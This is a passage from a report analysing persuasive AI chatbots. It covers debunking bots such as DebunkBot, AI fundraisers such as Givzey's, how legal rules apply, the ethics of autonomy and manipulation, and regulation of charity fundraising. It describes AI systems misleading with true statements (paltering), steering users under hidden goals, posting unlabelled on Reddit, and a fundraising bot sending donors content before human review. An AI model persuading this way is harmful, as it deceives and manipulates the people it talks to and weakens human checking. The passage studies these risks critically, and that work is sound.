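### Misleading people with true statements

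Existing safeguards deal better with false claims than with paltering, the use of true statements to mislead. When Costello and colleagues had a model argue for conspiracy theories, a truth constraint removed most of its false claims, but the conversations remained somewhat persuasive. The Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) records only whether a model tries to persuade, so it does not distinguish honest arguments from misleading ones.

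The legal rules are broader as written. Article 5 covers deceptive techniques even when they involve no false statement, and fraud law can cover half-truths. A prosecutor can show that a sponsor does not exist, but it is harder to prove deception when every sentence is accurate and the chatbot misled by omission.

Researchers could test for this by asking people factual questions after a conversation and comparing their answers with those of people who had read a balanced account. If the first group made more mistakes, the conversation would have misled them, even if every sentence in it was accurate. This test works only where the facts are settled, and it would not detect manipulation that does not change people's factual beliefs.

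### Small harms to many people

Suppose a shopping chatbot steers 10 million people towards products that cost €3 more than equally good ones. Together they lose €30 million, but no one loses enough to sue, and few would notice. Each person's loss would not easily count as significant harm under Article 5, and the total is far below the example of severe harm in OpenAI's framework.

Consumer law already prohibits undisclosed advertising in many countries, including all of the EU. However, enforcement often starts with complaints. In Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, only 22.3% of the people whom a chatbot tried to persuade noticed any bias, so a complaints system would miss most cases.

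A better method would be to assign users at random to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one, as the experiment did. A regulator could require large companies to run this comparison on their products and hand over the results. It would reveal a small average effect that no individual user could see, but only if the company chose a fair neutral version and reported honestly.

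## When is it right to use persuasive AI for a good cause?

An organization can use a persuasive chatbot legally and for a good cause and still treat people badly. For example, a health agency might use a chatbot to counter false beliefs about vaccines, or a charity might use a model to raise money from its supporters. Whether either use is acceptable depends on who chose the goal, whether people know about it and agree to the conversation, whether anyone checks the claims, how easily people can refuse, and who is responsible for errors.

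### What is already in use

Anyone can use the public version of DebunkBot for free. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that this version now runs on Google's Gemini instead of GPT-4, and that teachers have used it in lessons on critical thinking.

The persuasive effect probably persisted when the model changed. In the second experiment of *Just the facts*, with 903 people, GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 13.1 points more than an unrelated chat did, and earlier experiments succeeded with Claude and Gemini. Accuracy is less certain, because the fact-checker who found almost no errors in the 2024 study was checking GPT-4 Turbo. The operators therefore need a new check whenever they change the model.

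The team has also built bots for the social network Bluesky, and Rand said in the interview carried by To Vima that versions for X and Facebook were coming. When a user tags the bot under a post, it replies publicly with a judgement of the post's accuracy. The replies reach people who never volunteered for a study, including the post's author, but Rand gave no results. In Brazil, people used a WhatsApp chatbot called CoronaAI, offered by researchers, to check possible fake news about Covid-19, according to Brewminate's *Could AI Help Curb Conspiracy Theory Beliefs*. That shows some demand for such a service, but not whether it changed anyone's beliefs.

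On X, people already ask the commercial chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check posts. *@Grok Is This True?* found that the bots agreed on 52.6% of the posts they both rated, while on 13.6% one said true and the other said false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. Most people who asked Grok were Republicans, and most who asked Perplexity were Democrats. A health agency's bot might likewise serve mainly people who already trust the agency.

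Charities are further ahead in using persuasive AI. The American company Givzey sells AI fundraisers that text and email donors and send them videos of a talking avatar and notes handwritten by a robot. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can AI Raise Money and Not Replace Humans?* (2025) reports that these AI fundraisers raised $2 million for 50 institutions between October 2024 and July 2025. Pulse 2.0's *Givzey* reports that the total has since passed $20 million and that the company's 200 partners include UNICEF USA and the Salvation Army.

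These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much donors would have given anyway. Givzey also reports that 43% of the donors its bots engaged gave more than in the previous year, but it doesn't compare them with similar donors the bots didn't contact. One early customer, Illinois Tech, reported 28 gifts from 709 prospective donors, or about 4%.

### Does giving people evidence respect them?

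El-Sayed and colleagues note that the standard view in medical ethics has been that rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to a person's capacity to reason. Debunking with evidence seems to qualify. Someone who doubts the official account of 9/11 because jet fuel can't melt steel has given a reason. Having a bot explain that steel weakens long before it melts takes that reason seriously, and is less condescending than deciding that evidence can't change believers' minds.

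Opponents can reply that even true claims may undermine a person's autonomy, their ability to reach conclusions by their own judgement. DebunkBot's instructions fix its conclusion in advance, whereas in an argument between friends, either may change the other's mind. It also never gets tired, which Costello told Bittel may be an advantage over humans. A person may give in because they are worn out or cannot examine claims as quickly as the model makes them.

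According to Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion succeeds only when the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. Some evidence suggests that listeners scrutinise little in fast conversations. In the contest with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims.

Debunking seems to work without overwhelming people. In *Just the facts*, belief fell by 13.8 points when the model's replies were roughly half as long, compared with 10.9 points in the standard version. A single tailored message, which people can read at their own pace, kept an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect. The shorter conversations still contained nearly 600 words and about 18 factual claims, so the experiment did not test a leisurely exchange. But an operator who worries about wearing people down can slow the bot,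 shorten its replies and keep most of the benefit.

Persuasion with a hidden goal is harder to defend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. By that definition, a bot that conceals its purpose is manipulative even if everything it says is true. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a more influential account, which treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something in a way the manipulator thinks is faulty.

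Suppose a charity presents its bot as an independent guide to giving, but the bot uses accurate facts to steer everyone towards that charity. This fails the first test because the charity hides the bot's purpose. It probably fails the second too, because the charity is relying on donors to mistake a one-sided selection of facts for a balanced one. If the charity disclosed at the start that the bot was its own, presenting the same facts would be ordinary advocacy.

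El-Sayed and colleagues cite the view that manipulation is always wrong to some degree, but that other moral considerations can outweigh the wrong. A health agency might use this view to justify manipulating someone to stop them from drinking bleach as a cure, but it is a weak justification for a charity that wants slightly larger donations.

Openness doesn't remove every objection. The philosopher George Tsai argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of their ability to recognise or weigh those reasons themselves. It can also be insulting or intrusive. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) also argues that rational persuasion can wrong someone, but says the wrong lies in acting against the person's will.

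Someone who opens DebunkBot's website has asked for an argument, so on the second view the bot does not wrong them, even if its designers privately think they are foolish. A bot that replies uninvited to someone's post may be acting against that person's will, however politely it writes. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemic paternalism, which means interfering in people's inquiries for the sake of their own knowledge. That describes a debunking bot better than a fundraising one, because a charity wants the donor's money mainly to help someone else.

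### A health agency's debunking bot

The agency doesn't have to make persuasion the bot's goal. In one version of the *Just the facts* experiment, the researchers told the model to inform people without trying to persuade them. Conspiracy belief fell by 11.6 points, about as much as in the standard version. An agency could therefore instruct its bot to help people judge the evidence, publish that instruction, and expect a similar drop in belief.

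Telling people about the bot's purpose also seems to preserve most of its effect. When the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points instead of 10.9. The difference could easily have been chance, but the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 6 or 7 points, so openness may reduce the effect by a few points. A reduction that small is worth accepting to let people decide whether they want the conversation.

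The larger drawback is limited reach. Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024) reports that the researchers behind that year's study thought it unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot. They suggested offering one to people who search for terms related to conspiracy theories, and Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind* mentions a similar idea for Reddit. A link beside search results lets readers decide whether to talk to a chatbot, but they lose that choice when an unlabelled bot joins a forum discussion, as the Zurich researchers' bots did on Reddit.

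An agency can't check every reply before it appears, but it can test the bot on the claims people raise most often, have experts read a sample of conversations, and repeat both each time the model changes. Pennycook defends tolerating some mistakes, telling Popular Science that people are better off with mostly good evidence than without it. This argument is reasonable for claims about the Moon landings but weaker for questions about drug doses, where one wrong answer could injure someone.

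Checking conversations also conflicts with privacy. An agency needs records of conversations to find its bot's mistakes, and contact details to send corrections to the people who read them. It could make leaving an email address optional, delete the conversations after a fixed period and post corrections publicly. The agency should remain responsible for errors because it chose the model, wrote its instructions and presented it under an official name.

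Refusal should take one click and have no consequences, and the bot shouldn't answer a goodbye with one more argument.

### People who resisted the bot

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) give the fullest criticism of this research in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, published in *Media and Communication*. They read transcripts from the 2024 study to see how people resisted the bot. Some participants thought it was naive for believing whatever anyone had written down. Others were angry, including one who wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses."

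Wardle and colleagues warn that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, and that a bad experience with one bot could turn people against chatbots in general. Some participants had argued that liberals program all AI chatbots. Both kinds of harm could go unnoticed if belief fell on average.

Critics also object that researchers don't really control what they are testing. A bot given one paragraph of instructions produced about 1.4 million words of argument. It often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method based on open questions and reflective listening, without being told to. Nearly all the research has been in English and in rich countries, so a health agency elsewhere would have little evidence about how its bot might behave.

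The anger in the transcripts is weak evidence that beliefs grew stronger, because people can be furious with a persuader without becoming more certain of their belief. To show that the bot made some people more certain, researchers would have to compare the share whose ratings rose after debunking with the share whose ratings rose after an unrelated chat.

Several results in *Just the facts*, which appeared four months later, bear on the criticism, though the paper is not framed as a reply. Its experiments vary the instructions one at a time, so they show which ones matter. Belief fell on average at every starting level, and by 8.0 points among people who considered their theory very important to their worldview. In pooled data from three experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, which supports Wardle and colleagues' point that opinions of the messenger matter. Belief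 still fell by 10.7 points among people with low trust. These results don't rule out harm to a minority, so an agency should follow up with people who leave angry as well as those who leave convinced.

A chatbot that only asks questions might provoke less resistance. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) had a bot ask people for their reasons and then their reservations, without supplying any facts. Belief in conspiracy theories fell. Meyer and colleagues argue that this approach respects autonomy and avoids manipulation.

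However, reflection also weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the idea that spicy food is good for the metabolism, by about as much. A method that lowers confidence in true and false beliefs alike doesn't help people tell which beliefs to drop. An operator who decides which beliefs to question can also use the questions to push a hidden agenda. If the AI presents relevant evidence instead, people can at least check it.

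### Theories that turn out to be true

Bittel writes that DebunkBot argues against a theory unless it is provably true. This exception is too narrow, because many claims are neither proven nor refuted. In the experiments on arguing for conspiracy theories, an AI checker rated about 2% of participants' theories true and placed about 7% between true and false. If a health agency's bot had 100,000 conversations with the same mix of theories, about 2,000 would concern true theories and about 7,000 unsettled ones.

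A bot that argued against every conspiracy theory would make most people's beliefs more accurate, but its mistakes could be unusually harmful. A patient who suspects that a manufacturer has hidden a drug's side effects may be right, and a persuasive bot could talk them out of reporting a symptom. If the truth came out later, people would also have good reason to distrust other advice from the agency running the bot.

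On an unsettled question such as the origin of Covid-19, an agency's bot could correct specific errors, set out the evidence for a natural origin and for a laboratory leak, and explain what experts disagree about. In the experiments on recent shootings, Costello and colleagues' bot shifted to urging caution when facts were scarce, but it was still instructed to argue against the participant's theory. Instructing the bot to match its confidence to the evidence would suit such cases better, and would let it agree with a believer who was right.

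### A charity's fundraising bot

Most people who get a message from Save the Children expect it to ask for money, so a chatbot writing for the charity doesn't have to look neutral. But donors may not know that a chatbot is writing to them, or how hard its operators have told it to push for a donation.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Givzey's bots identify themselves as AI, though its article *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* notes that the avatar looks like a real person. Illinois Tech lists its bot, Scarlet, on the fundraising team's web page, and donors to William & Mary wish its bot, Wren, happy holidays. Some donors surely mean this as a joke, but others may slowly come to treat the bot as an acquaintance, so telling them once that it is AI, at the start of a relationship that lasts for years, is probably not enough.

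The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* tells British charities to be more open about their use of AI when the risk of misleading donors is greater. Sometimes a published policy is enough, but at other times donors need to know about a particular use. The regulator also expects a person to check AI-written content before the charity uses it, and expects charities to monitor chatbots that operate without immediate supervision.

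Practice in America has been looser. Susan Lewers, who supervises Scarlet, described "a moment of panic" after the bot made an end-of-year video and texted it to all its donors before she had seen it. The bot had used only approved material, and Lewers was pleased with the result. But a person could easily have checked the video first, because every donor got the same one.

Under the British code, set out in the Fundraising Regulator's *Behaviour when fundraising*, charities need evidence for any claim donors are likely to take literally, and must not mislead by leaving things out. Both rules matter for a bot like the one in the Save the Children experiment, which was told to explain what a donation achieves. If it writes that £5 protects a child for a year, the charity must be able to show this is true.

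The code also bars undue pressure and unreasonable persistence, and requires fundraisers to end the interaction when asked. The Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Asking for donations without pressuring donors* notes that one person may be comfortable with an approach that another finds oppressive. Human fundraisers can hear hesitation in someone's voice, and they have to stop when their shift ends. A charity has to build limits into a bot, for example by capping the number of requests and treating "not now" as a refusal.

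Givzey's opt-out rate of 0.1% suggests that few donors object strongly. Each of its bots handles about 1,000 donors, so on average one donor per bot opts out. The rate is hard to interpret because people who dislike a message often ignore it without unsubscribing. Complaints, cancelled gifts and a survey of donors who stopped replying would be better evidence.

When something goes wrong, the Fundraising Regulator holds the charity responsible, even for AI that a hired fundraiser uses. This gives charities a reason to be careful, but a small charity can hardly inspect a supplier's model. The regulator has no power over suppliers, and in September 2026 it could only encourage them to reflect its guidance in their products and advice, as UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* reports. A charity can protect itself somewhat by refusing to sign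 a contract that denies it access to the AI's instructions and conversations.

### Competing for the same money

The British code forbids charities to encourage donors to cancel or change an existing donation in favour of another charity. A malaria charity whose bot persuaded people to move their monthly donations from a donkey sanctuary would break the code, even if everything the bot said was true and the money saved more lives.

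The rule can keep donations from moving to charities that do far more good per pound. But without it, every charity could use a tireless AI persuader on the others' supporters, since each thinks its own cause is important, and that would be worse. A fair compromise is to let donors ask for a comparison. Someone who asks an independent adviser where £100 would do the most good has agreed to hear that their favourite charity is a poor choice. The adviser should still disclose who pays for it. It should also disclose what it counts as good, because a donor who cares most about animals, for example, isn't making a factual mistake.

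Charities can also compete without naming each other. Suppose two charities each receive £50,000 a year from the same donors. A fundraising bot costs £5,000 and draws £10,000 away from a rival that doesn't have one. The table shows what one charity has left after paying for its bot.

| Invented example | Rival has no bot | Rival has a bot |
|---|---|---|
| Charity has no bot | £50,000 | £40,000 |
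| Charity has a bot | £55,000 | £45,000 |

Buying the bot leaves the charity £5,000 better off whatever its rival does. But if both buy one, each ends up with £45,000, less than if neither had. The £10,000 they spend goes to the supplier, and donors get twice as many messages.

The outcome changes if the bots increase total giving. In this example, donors would have to give at least £10,000 more in total for the charities to break even. Experiments haven't yet shown whether persuasive conversations increase total giving, so the $20 million raised through Givzey's bots can't be counted as $20 million more for good causes.

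Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones, but early results give some reason for doubt. Bucknell University raised over $250,000 after assigning some of its best donors to the bot. William & Mary started with people who had never given or seemed unlikely to give much, and its head of fundraising thought better prospects would have brought better results. If the bot works best with a long list of generous supporters, it favours institutions that already have one.

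The competition may soon involve AI on both sides. UK Fundraising's *AI and fundraising* reports that one charity has published an appeal addressed to AI agents, some of which have a budget to spend on their users' behalf.

### Who decides what models will argue for?

Even if every charity and agency had the same model, its supplier would have power over all of them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could favor one side of a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. For example, two charities on opposite sides of the debate over assisted dying might use the same model, but it would help one more than the other if it wrote a forceful case for the first and a hedged, apologetic case for the second.

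GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories protects people from deception. But a company can also make its model refuse to argue for unpopular or inconvenient views, and users may never notice the missing arguments. Companies could reduce this danger by publishing the positions their models refuse to argue for, with reasons. Outsiders could test other positions by giving a model identical instructions for both sides of an issue and measuring how well each version persuades people.

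Switching suppliers offers some protection, as DebunkBot's move from GPT-4 to Gemini shows. A charity or agency could also run an open model on its own computers to escape a supplier's control, but it would have to provide all the safeguards itself.

Wardle and colleagues want an independent advisory board to assess whether researchers should try to persuade people on a given topic at all. A board could stop a health agency from treating an open question as settled, or ask why the agency corrects one group's false beliefs and not another's. The board would also gain some of the power it was meant to check, so it should make its membership and the reasons for its decisions public, and include people who distrust the agency.

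*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving users more control. It argues that automated rhetoric of the kind that drives social media feeds weakens people's ownership of their views, and calls for personal AI systems that help people seek the truth for themselves. Someone could ask such an assistant to examine a charity's appeal or to argue against their own favourite theory. The user would choose the goal and could end the conversation at any time. The assistant's answers would still depend on whoever trained it, and the people most attached to a false belief might be the least likely to ask for opposing arguments.
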